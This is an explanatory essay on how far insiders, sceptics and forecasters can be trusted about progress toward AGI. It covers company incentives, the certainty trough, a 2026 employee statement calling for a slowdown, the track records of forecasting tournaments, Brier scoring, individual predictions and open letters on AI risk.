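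Fundraising is a stronger reason to distrust what companies announce. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year", which requires managing investors' expectations. More sceptical participants said that companies have an incentive to exaggerate because they have to satisfy investors, whereas academics have to satisfy reviewers. But the company researchers in those interviews spoke anonymously and weren't raising money, and most still saw a clear path to AGI. This suggests that they believe what their employers say, though they could all be wrong.

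A company's statements in a securities filing also deserve more trust than its remarks at a product launch, because it can face legal action for misleading investors in the filing. In a November 2026 filing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI.

Selection effects are harder to allow for. Participants at the companies told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them. If companies mostly attract believers, most of their staff will believe in AGI whatever the private evidence shows. People who joined as sceptics and came to believe, or joined as believers and lost faith, would be more informative, but nobody seems to have counted either group.

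People who already agree may then reinforce one another. Participants generally reported that their colleagues thought much as they did, and those at frontier companies said they regularly discussed self-improving AI, with their leaders' encouragement. One of them contrasted this with universities, where people feared losing funding if they raised the subject. Goldman's point about followers applies equally to staff at these companies and to a university department where everyone has learned to be wary of the subject.

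Sceptics have interests of their own. LeCun founded AMI Labs to build the world models he thinks LLMs lack. Chollet co-founded Ndea, which is pursuing a different route to AGI. Marcus has promoted symbolic methods for decades and written books critical of the industry, and Hanna and Bender published *The AI Con* in 2025. If scaled-up LLMs became AGI, AMI Labs and Ndea would lose their main selling point, and Marcus, Hanna and Bender would lose some of their reputation. Sutskever's view that the age of scaling is over also suits him, since he now runs a company with far less computing power than OpenAI.

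Nobody appears to have measured how much these interests affect sceptics' judgement either. In several cases the opinion clearly came before the interest. LeCun was already calling LLMs doomed while he worked for Meta, which was spending heavily on them, so his present company cannot be the reason for his view. Many engineers believed in AGI before they owned shares in AI companies. Such interests may do more to keep people from changing their minds than to shape their opinions in the first place, and that would affect both camps.

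### Does distance lend enchantment?

Sociologists of science have a theory that the people closest to a technology should be the least confident about it. Harry Collins, who spent decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, summed it up as "distance lends enchantment". People who run an experiment know how unreliable the equipment was and how many choices they could have made differently. They leave out most of these doubts when they write up the result, and textbook writers and journalists leave out more when they repeat it. People who see only the finished result are therefore more certain of it than those who produced it.

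Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at Edinburgh, refined the idea after studying the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. The engineers who designed the systems were quite uncertain how accurate the missiles would be. Managers and officials one step away, who were committed to the programme but did not do the technical work, were the least uncertain. Uncertainty rose again among outsiders who distrusted the whole enterprise or backed a rival technology, such as bombers. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the line dips in the middle, and MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough.

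If AI follows this pattern, people who train models should be less sure about AGI than executives, investors and enthusiastic customers, and critics with rival methods should doubt it most. Huang, who supplies the chips, fits the pattern because he declared without hedging that AGI had arrived. Brockman, who works much closer to the models, also fits because he was more cautious. But it is easy to find two executives who fit a theory, so a proper test needs more people.

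O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from their 2024 survey of AI researchers that the people closest to AI are less certain. To show this, they would have had to measure how certain people were and how close they were to the technology, then compare the two, but they report no measure of certainty. They found that no single worry about AI dominated, but people in a group can hold many different opinions and each be sure of their own. Their closest result to a measure of uncertainty is the 25% who neither agreed nor disagreed that AGI is inevitable, and there is no matching figure for people further from the technology.

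The team asked how much each person's job involved AI. Three quarters answered "mostly", a fifth "somewhat" and about 5% "slightly". These answers could have served as a rough measure of distance from the technology, but the published comparisons group people by gender, sector and attitudes instead. The comparison by sector slightly supports the theory that people closer to the technology are less enchanted with it. Among researchers in firms, 7% named hype as their main worry, against 4% of the others, though most firms do not build frontier models. A comparison with the British public suggests the opposite. In a 2023 government survey, 36% of the public did not think AI could have a positive effect on people's lives, a view shared by fewer than 1% of the researchers.

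The interviews also fit Collins's version badly, since researchers at frontier companies are the closest to the work and most of them saw a clear path. MacKenzie's version can explain this if academics count as outsiders with rival approaches. But a theory will fit almost any result if its user can decide afterwards where each group belongs. LEAP's forecasts also show no obvious trough, because its industry staff mostly agreed with its other experts.

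The reaction to METR's work at Anthropic is a better example. Cotra works at METR but took no part in that project and did not see the hidden evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she concluded from the public version that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed its threshold, which requires progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as the plausible cause. The people who had seen everything were more hesitant. MacKenzie's theory predicts that someone one step away, like Cotra, would be more confident than they were. But Anthropic may have had other reasons to hesitate, since lawyers check every word of a securities filing, and Cotra could be right.

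### The July 2026 statement

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Pachocki, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. The signatories warn that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI abilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of deliberately slowing frontier AI development.

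The statement is strong evidence that many people at competing companies, including some of the most senior, want the world to have that option, but it is much weaker evidence about AGI. The text mentions neither AGI nor scaling, and describes the amount of acceleration as hard to predict. It also describes the companies' beliefs, which signatories may not share. Laura Weidinger, a researcher at Google, began her comment "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity". The signatures also don't show what share of employees agree, because nobody has published how many read the statement and decided not to sign.

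Asking for restraint goes only partly against an AI company's interests, so the request is only somewhat more credible than a sales pitch. The signatories asked for a slowdown that would also bind their competitors, and ordinary employees risked little by signing because chief executives had signed too. Saying that a company's product may soon be too powerful to control also makes the product sound impressive. A company that slowed down alone would give stronger evidence of its beliefs, because it would be sacrificing more.

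Some of the personal comments reveal more than the statement. Stephanie Chan, also at Google, has worked in AI for a decade and wrote that progress kept surprising her, however often she updated her predictions. Her colleague Matthew Rahtz had spent three years evaluating what models can do and still found the recent pace "a shock". Both had expected too little, so company hype had not misled them, but their private access had not kept them from being wrong about their own field. People who found the pace unremarkable had less reason to sign, so the comments can't show how common such surprise is.

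### Insiders who disagree, and insiders who leave

Private evidence does not settle the question of AGI, because the people who see it disagree. Brockman expects text models to reach AGI, while Hassabis suspects that one or two more breakthroughs are needed. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived years ago. They differ partly over definitions, but Brockman and Hassabis disagree about the method itself, and each can see his own company's unreleased models. Among the frontier researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, one compared self-improving AI to an event horizon beyond which he could see nothing. Another thought AI research might be automated and that this might turn out to be "not that big of a deal".

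Former employees disagree just as widely, although they ought to be good witnesses because they have seen the private evidence and no longer depend on the company for a salary. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, which forecasts very rapid progress, and LeCun left Meta convinced that LLMs are a dead end. Sutskever, who left OpenAI, is somewhere between them: he thinks today's models generalise far worse than people, but he signed the July statement and commented that future AI will be "extraordinarily powerful compared to anything that exists today".

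Leaving one company doesn't make a person neutral, either. Sutskever runs a competitor to OpenAI, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who also signed the statement, is chief scientist of another, Thinking Machines. Their inside knowledge also goes out of date. Sutskever left in May 2024, during the flat part of OpenAI's loss record and nearly two years before the turn. His experience there could help explain why scaling disappointed OpenAI at the time, but he could not have predicted from it what the company would manage in 2026.

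## Whose predictions about AI have held up?

No group has been reliably right about AI. In the 1950s and 1960s, the founders of the field greatly overestimated how fast it would progress, while most forecasters in the 2020s, including AI researchers, have underestimated progress, especially in mathematics. AI specialists have recently made smaller errors than superforecasters, but their forecasts were mostly about test scores, and nobody has a record of correct predictions about AGI.

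### The founders and their critic

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote one of the first AI programs, which proved theorems in logic. In 1958 they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. They also expected computers to write music that critics would value, and most theories in psychology to take the form of programs. None of this had happened by 1968. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, in 1996, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, both nearly thirty years later than predicted.

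Simon's 1965 forecast was closer to a modern prediction of AGI. He wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him, so this forecast should probably not count against him, although people still repeat it more often than the other two forecasts.

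The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no training in computing. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND, he argued that work on translation, problem solving and pattern recognition had begun with quick successes and then stalled. He compared researchers who counted those successes as progress towards human intelligence to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon. He was right that the researchers were too optimistic, though they were slow to admit it.

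Dreyfus's predictions about what computers would never do have held up less well. He thought people understand everyday language through their bodies and through know-how that nobody can write down as rules. He was largely right about rules, since hand-written ones never produced fluent conversation. But in the 1992 edition of his book on the limits of computers, he also doubted that neural networks would generalise as people do unless they had human needs and a human body. Language models have neither, yet they handle ambiguous everyday sentences well. Dreyfus had also written, correctly, that the chess programs of the time played badly, so his 1967 loss to Mac Hack, a chess program from MIT, refuted him less than his opponents claimed.

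Dreyfus's record suggests that outsiders can recognize when researchers draw a conclusion their result doesn't support, even if they can't tell where the method's limits are.

### A famous finding that rested on a spreadsheet error

Famous failures make a poor sample, because people remember them for being failures. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala started with a larger set of 257 past predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, which is near enough to be exciting but too far away for anyone to check soon. They found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

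They also reported that 62 experts and 33 non-experts gave similar dates. Many writers have cited this as evidence that expertise is worthless for predicting AGI.

In 2016 Katja Grace found that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of expert and non-expert predictions was a mistake. The public data had no column showing who was an expert. The two had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. A leading researcher who gave an argument instead of just an opinion would therefore have counted as a non-expert. Several people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed there had been an error.

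The study therefore provides no evidence either way on whether experts and lay people make similar predictions. Grace's project sorted the same predictors by occupation and found that AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, as one would expect if optimists choose to work on AGI. The cluster at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on the faulty column, but it may partly reflect who publishes dates, because people who think AGI is centuries away have little reason to write about it.

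### The tournament of 2022

A better test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT was released. In it, 169 people forecast answers to 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They worked alone and in teams over several stages, and could win money for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The group included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). An early summary, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, instead lists 89 experts and 80 superforecasters.

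By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the questions were known. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI later achieved, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. MATH contains math contest problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long passages of text.

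| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better every time, though they also thought each of these results less likely than not. Their advantage in knowledge was also smaller than the word "expert" suggests. Astral Codex Ten's 2023 blog post *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he met, but he saw only a small part of the tournament and may have missed people with that expertise. McCluskey also recalled that many superforecasters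 saw recent progress as the same sort of hype that had preceded earlier disappointments. That was a reasonable starting point given Simon and Minsky's record, but it misled them in 2022.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views about the threats to humanity.

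### Scoring the Olympiad forecast

The Brier score, which LEAP uses, is a common way to grade forecasts of yes-or-no events. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 1.

For the Olympiad gold medal, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% gets a score of (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955, and the experts' forecast of 8.6% gets (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, much better than either group's score.

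The rule has the useful property that forecasters do best by reporting what they really believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on what the forecaster reports, and the term before it is smallest, at zero, when p equals q.

The experts' lead on this question was about 0.12, which comes to only about 0.003 when averaged over 38 questions. Two ordinary questions could cancel that lead. Suppose superforecasters gave each of two events a 5% chance, experts gave each 25%, and neither event happened. The superforecasters would score 0.0025 on each question and the experts 0.0625, so the superforecasters would gain 0.06 on each, or 0.12 in total.

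The experts' greater faith in technology seems to have hurt their accuracy on climate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* calls this parity, but the questions covered a mixture of subjects, so the result is weak evidence about who understands AI.

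The size of the experts' advantage also depends on the scoring rule. Under −log p, the penalty developers use to train language models, the superforecasters score 3.8 and the experts 2.5, which is 35% smaller. The experts' penalty is only about 12% smaller under the Brier rule, because the logarithmic rule penalizes people more for being nearly certain and wrong.

Experts and superforecasters both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters, expert or not, failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. The questions favored these formulas, since many were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than choosing between experts and superforecasters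 would have.

### Test scores since 2021

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid the forecasting company Hypermind to collect predictions of how well AI would do on the benchmarks MATH and MMLU over the next four years. A year later the best MATH score was 50.3%, while the forecasters had predicted 12.7%. Most of the jump came from one Google model, Minerva, which raised the record from 7% to 50%.

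Steinhardt thought at the time that experts, himself included, had been even further off. When he scored the second year in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), the order had changed. The Metaculus crowd did best, with his own forecasts about level, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind. He suspected that the experts had improved partly because they put in more effort. He had first judged them on hallway remarks, the kind the press mostly quotes, while the later forecasts were formal probabilities with a little money at stake.

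His ranking rests on only two tests, and because the tournament hadn't asked about 2023, he graded its participants against the then-current Metaculus forecast for 2024. Still, the tournament's final results later supported his ranking of experts and superforecasters. The success of Metaculus also makes it harder to compare experts with lay people, because anyone can forecast there and the site attracts people who follow AI closely, whatever their qualifications.

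By 2025, people who followed AI closely could predict many of its test scores well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* evaluates forecasts for 2025 from the open online survey whose median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2030. Nearly three quarters of the survey's 421 participants said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less.

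| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
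| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These enthusiasts overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and greatly overestimated public concern. They underestimated revenue by almost half, although the survey had given them an outdated starting figure. OpenAI also raised its rating from medium to high for the danger that its models could help people make biological and similar weapons, an increase the enthusiasts had given only a 30% chance.

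The AI researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey knew the field's methods but misjudged which tasks would prove hard, expecting some advances too early and others too late. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but none did. They expected a machine to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, around 2050, but AI systems did so in 2025.

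LEAP's panel has also been too cautious about software. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, however, so a few more solutions raise the score a lot. A reader commented on the post that GPT-5.2 solved five problems and that earlier models had between them already solved three.

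Judging a panel this early can also make it look more cautious than it is, because a forecast that is too slow can fail within weeks, as this one did, while one that is too fast can't fail until its deadline. Even if half of LEAP's forecasts for 2030 were too high and half too low, almost all the errors found in the first few years would be low forecasts. The panel was too cautious about mathematics and coding, but that doesn't show it is too cautious about everything. Its forecasts for drugs, taxis and electricity will take longer to check.

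### The mathematics of 2026

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven math problems, known as the Millennium Prize Problems. Only one had been solved by the summer of 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey asked experts how likely AI was to solve one or substantially help to. The median expert said 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. About a year after the survey, OpenAI's model solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem.

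The 60% figure, which Murphy and colleagues put in their summary, has held up reasonably well, since a 60% chance by 2040 allows for the event happening early. The 10% forecast for 2027 did badly, with a Brier score of 0.81. That miss would mean little alone, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, but it followed errors in the same direction on the Olympiad, MATH and MMLU.

Those four misses are not independent, though, because AI became good at mathematics faster than most people expected, and that one surprise affected the results of every question about mathematics.

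The 2027 forecast may still officially count as correct, because LEAP's rules require credible reports from the Clay Institute that a solution exists. The institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, so it could not award one for a September 2026 proof before September 2028. Several panelists gave low probabilities for this reason, and as forecasts about procedure they were sound. The proof is better evidence of what AI can do than the official outcome of the forecast.

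The panelists' reasons are more informative than their numbers. Those who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, later revealed to be Navier–Stokes, and might need another 12 to 18 months. Sceptics mostly ignored this or dismissed it as corporate talk. One expert cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of the problems. Hassabis had a commercial interest and was wrong about which company would solve the problem, but his timing was off by only a few months. The president was wrong despite having no product to sell and knowing the problems as well as anyone.

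Other panelists thought current language models could not do such work because it needed deep conceptual breakthroughs and perhaps entirely new architectures. They were wrong about the date, but outsiders can't tell whether they were also wrong about architectures, because the design of OpenAI's internal model is secret.

Opinion about AI's mathematical ability had to change quickly in 2026. In February, eleven mathematicians gave AI systems ten research problems and a week to solve them. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* concluded that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians". By July, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), AI had made significant contributions to research on its own, for example on the unit distance problem, an old question about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly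 one unit apart. Both statements can be true, because mathematicians still choose problems, judge which results matter and teach.

Even the best forecasters had trouble predicting AI's progress. Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421 people in the 2025 contest. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she writes that her January forecast of how long a software task AI could manage already looked too conservative by early March. She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Over the summer she decided that this prediction had clearly failed, but when she checked, she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

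### Individual records

People tend to remember the predictions that suit them, so the same rule has to apply to everyone. A prediction counts here only if it named a result and a deadline, or said that a machine would never do a particular thing. This excludes Marcus's 2022 headline that deep learning was "hitting a wall" and Huang's statement that AGI has arrived.

In January 2022 **Yann LeCun** told Lex Fridman that if you push a table, an object on it moves too, and that he believed no text anywhere explains this. He concluded that a language model trained on text would never learn it, even a "GPT-5000". OpenAI's models answered the question correctly within about a year. LeCun might say that a right answer doesn't show understanding, but he chose the example himself. The failed prediction counts for more than an unlucky guess would because it followed directly from his theory of what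 text leaves out. His general view that machines would find the physical world harder than language has held up better, as the laundry forecast shows, though he set no deadline for it.

**Geoffrey Hinton**, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Five years later hospitals still needed radiologists, and demand for them in the United States has grown since. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His claim was wrong about jobs, and it is hard to grade even on images because he named no test. He knew as much about neural networks as anyone alive, but much less about radiologists' work, which includes advising other doctors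 and talking to patients.

In March 2024, Gary Marcus predicted that the year would bring seven to ten GPT-4-level models, no GPT-5 or a disappointing one, price wars, no robust solution to hallucinations, and modest profits. Most of this came true, and GPT-5 did not appear until August 2025. His prediction that there would be no massive advance is harder to grade, because OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in autumn 2024 and they turned out to be very important.

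Gary Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage runs until the end of 2027. If AI can do at least eight of the bet's ten tasks by then, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. As a plain wager, those terms make sense for Brundage only if he thought his chance of winning was above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. One task is to turn proofs written in ordinary mathematical language into a form a computer can check, and AI can now do much of that. Whether AI has completed others, such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, will depend on the judges. Marcus deserves credit for offering terms that could prove him wrong, which few people on either side have done.

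**Daniel Kokotajlo.** Kokotajlo, who trained in philosophy, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story, in August 2021, before he joined OpenAI. More than a year before ChatGPT, he described a wave of excitement about chatbots, models that handle images as well as text, large sums spent on training, and American restrictions on selling chips to China. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate ideological territories by the middle of the decade, which has not happened to nearly the extent he described. The forecast was still remarkably good for one so detailed, and hardly any credentialed experts published anything comparable.

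*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, has so far predicted faster progress than has occurred. It predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score at the end of the year was 80.9%. Its central events, an AI that codes better than any human and then superintelligence, are set in 2027 and can't be graded yet. Kokotajlo's own median was already a little later than the story's date, and he moved it to about 2030 during 2025. The team's timelines have since shortened again, most recently by a small amount in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). Revising a forecast in public is good practice, but readers should grade each version by its date, because otherwise a forecaster who keeps adjusting will always seem to have been nearly right.

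His results in the 2025 contest were good but not exceptional. According to the AI Futures Project, he came 41st of 413, and 8th of the 138 who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model. He did worst on the question about RE-Bench, where he expected faster progress than occurred.

**Company leaders.** Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. By any ordinary reading he was wrong, since the best model at the end of 2025 still failed more than a quarter of OSWorld's simple computer tasks. Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but he didn't say whose code he meant. Six months later, this was true of some teams at his company, Anthropic, but not of the software industry.

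Most leaders' predictions of when AGI will arrive can't be judged yet. Murphy and colleagues summarise the predicted dates as 2026 to 2029. Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI "could" come as early as 2026, a claim no outcome can refute. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind has been more precise and more consistent. He was already pointing to 2028 in 2011, when most of his colleagues thought the subject disreputable, and in 2023 he still gave even odds of AGI by then. His forecast will be one of the field's most impressive if AGI arrives by 2028, and if it doesn't, his 50% estimate will receive a Brier penalty of only 0.25 out of a possible 1.

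### Does being right about tests mean being right about AGI?

Forecasters cannot learn from feedback on AGI, since it can arrive only once. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend holding frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away and recording which kinds of forecaster do best. The results would help show whose longer-term forecasts deserve more weight, assuming that skill at short-term forecasting carries over to long-term forecasting.

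The institute tested a version of that assumption using the 2022 tournament and found no support for it. It compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various long-term dangers, and all the correlations were close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried about the future than the least accurate quarter. This evidence is indirect because the long-term questions were about catastrophes, not whether scaling leads to AGI, but no closer test seems to exist.

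The link may be weak because people can get an excellent forecasting record by extending the current trend, without any view about AGI. In the tournament, this method beat most individual forecasters. Such a record shows sensible judgment about next year, but the argument about AGI is over whether the trend will continue and whether it measures what matters.

People who disagree about AGI often make similar predictions for the next year. In the 2025 contest, those who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid progress on tests and still have a long timeline if they think the tests are a poor measure of progress towards HLMI. When both camps predict the same scores, we can't use the scores to judge which camp is right.

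Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, looked for short-term questions that would do more to narrow the disagreement. His team brought together 22 people in two groups, one that put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and one that put it at 0.1%. They spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely came to understand each other's arguments. The team then asked how much they would change their minds if various events did or did not happen by 2030. Karger told Luisa Rodriguez in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the best single question would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but they disagreed over what would follow and how soon.

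Short-term predictions bear on AGI when they follow from a theory about what current methods can and cannot do. LeCun's prediction about the table did, and so did the claim that language models could not do creative mathematics. The failure of the mathematics claim should count against the theory behind it. A forecast that next year's score will be 10 points higher has no such theory behind it, so nobody's view of AGI should change much if it comes true.

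The next set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. In one, participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters said 1% and domain experts 9%. If he does, the experts will again have been less wrong, with a Brier score of 0.83 against 0.98. Both forecasts depend partly on what Bostrom would be willing to call AGI.

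## How are credentials and expert consensus used and misused in the argument?

People who argue about AGI cite Turing Awards, lists of signatures, survey percentages and their rivals' lack of degrees, but seldom forecasting records. Each of these can be evidence, but often for a narrower claim than the person citing it wants to prove.

### Citing a famous name

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and journalists call all three "godfathers" of AI. Since 2023, Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could wipe out humanity. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun told Fortune he has "zero concerns" about that. People quote whichever of the three shares their view of the danger, so both sides can truthfully say that a founder of the field agrees with them.

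Hinton, Bengio and LeCun differ much less about dates. In May 2023 Hinton predicted that digital intelligence would overtake people in 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence", and Bengio gave the same range that August. LeCun wrote in October 2024 that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, so citing him for the view that AGI is far off is a mistake. He and Hinton disagree about the method. Hinton thinks language models already understand what they say, while LeCun thinks they won't lead to human-level AI.

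*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an essay prompted by Hinton's warnings, considers how much the achievements of Hinton and two fellow pioneers should count. A friend of the essay's author had been unmoved by arguments about AI risk until Hinton spoke up. The essay grants that three or four decades in the field make the pioneers experts on deep learning, but notes that many other people are too, and that those who build the newest models know more about the details. The pioneers stand out because they backed neural networks when most researchers preferred hand-written rules and symbols, and kept going through years of little progress.

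The essay also gives reasons to discount that success. The pioneers chose neural networks largely because the networks resemble the brain, which is probably not why they work so well, and like almost everyone else, the three failed to foresee the recent pace of progress. A reader objected that they imitated the brain because it is so capable, which led them to capable networks. The objection has some force, since a hunch can be worth following even if the explanation for it is wrong. But researchers backed many methods in those decades, and those who backed the one that worked were bound to look far-sighted afterwards. The essay concludes that the pioneers deserve more weight than most other sources on AI risk, but that any individual deserves less weight here than in most fields, because nobody is an expert on AI risk the way climatologists are experts on warming.

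That seems right, and it applies at least as well to the path to AGI. Leaving out Hinton, Bengio or LeCun can mislead a reader more than overrating all three. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each expert is three times as likely to take the correct side as the wrong one, and that a reader starts with even odds on whether AI could cause human extinction. A reader who hears only from Hinton and Bengio should move to 9 to 1, or 90%, while one who hears only from LeCun should move to 25%. A reader who hears from all three should end up at 75%, or back at 50% if Bengio's agreement with Hinton adds no evidence.

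Citing a famous expert can disprove a sweeping claim about what experts believe. Critics used to complain that hardly any modern machine-learning experts shared the worries about AI risk, but that became impossible to maintain once Hinton and Bengio voiced them. LeCun's disagreement likewise refutes the claim that everyone who understands neural networks expects them to become AGI.

Experts' fame also gives them credibility on subjects outside their field. *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reports LeCun's warning that AI companies face a "big bubble explosion" unless they raise their prices. His Turing Award lends little authority to a claim about business, and he made this one while raising $1 billion for a rival approach.

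### Collecting signatures

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Bengio, Elon Musk and Gary Marcus. Pranksters added some early names without permission, including LeCun's. Two more statements followed, and mathematicians published a very different one in June 2026.

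| Statement | What it asked for | What a signatory had to believe about AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | That machines outsmarting people is a possibility worth discussing |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | That AI could some day be powerful enough to kill everyone |
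| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | That superintelligence is plausible enough to be worth banning |
| Leiden Declaration, June 2026 | Disclosure of AI use in mathematics, proper credit, peer review and regulation of the industry | Nothing |

None of the four commits anyone to a date for AGI, or to a view on whether scaling or language models will lead to it. Marcus, for example, signed the letter even though he doubted in 2023, as he does now, that language models lead to AGI. He explained his signature in the essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, arguing that unreliable AI in wide use was dangerous enough. Two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, contacted the letter's first hundred signatories to ask why they had signed. Relatively few of those they reached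 were worried about a looming threat to humanity.

The pause letter also cited experts in support of a view of AI that they rejected. Its first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* to support its claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" poses profound risks. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors of the paper replied that they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations but objected to its "fearmongering and AI hype".

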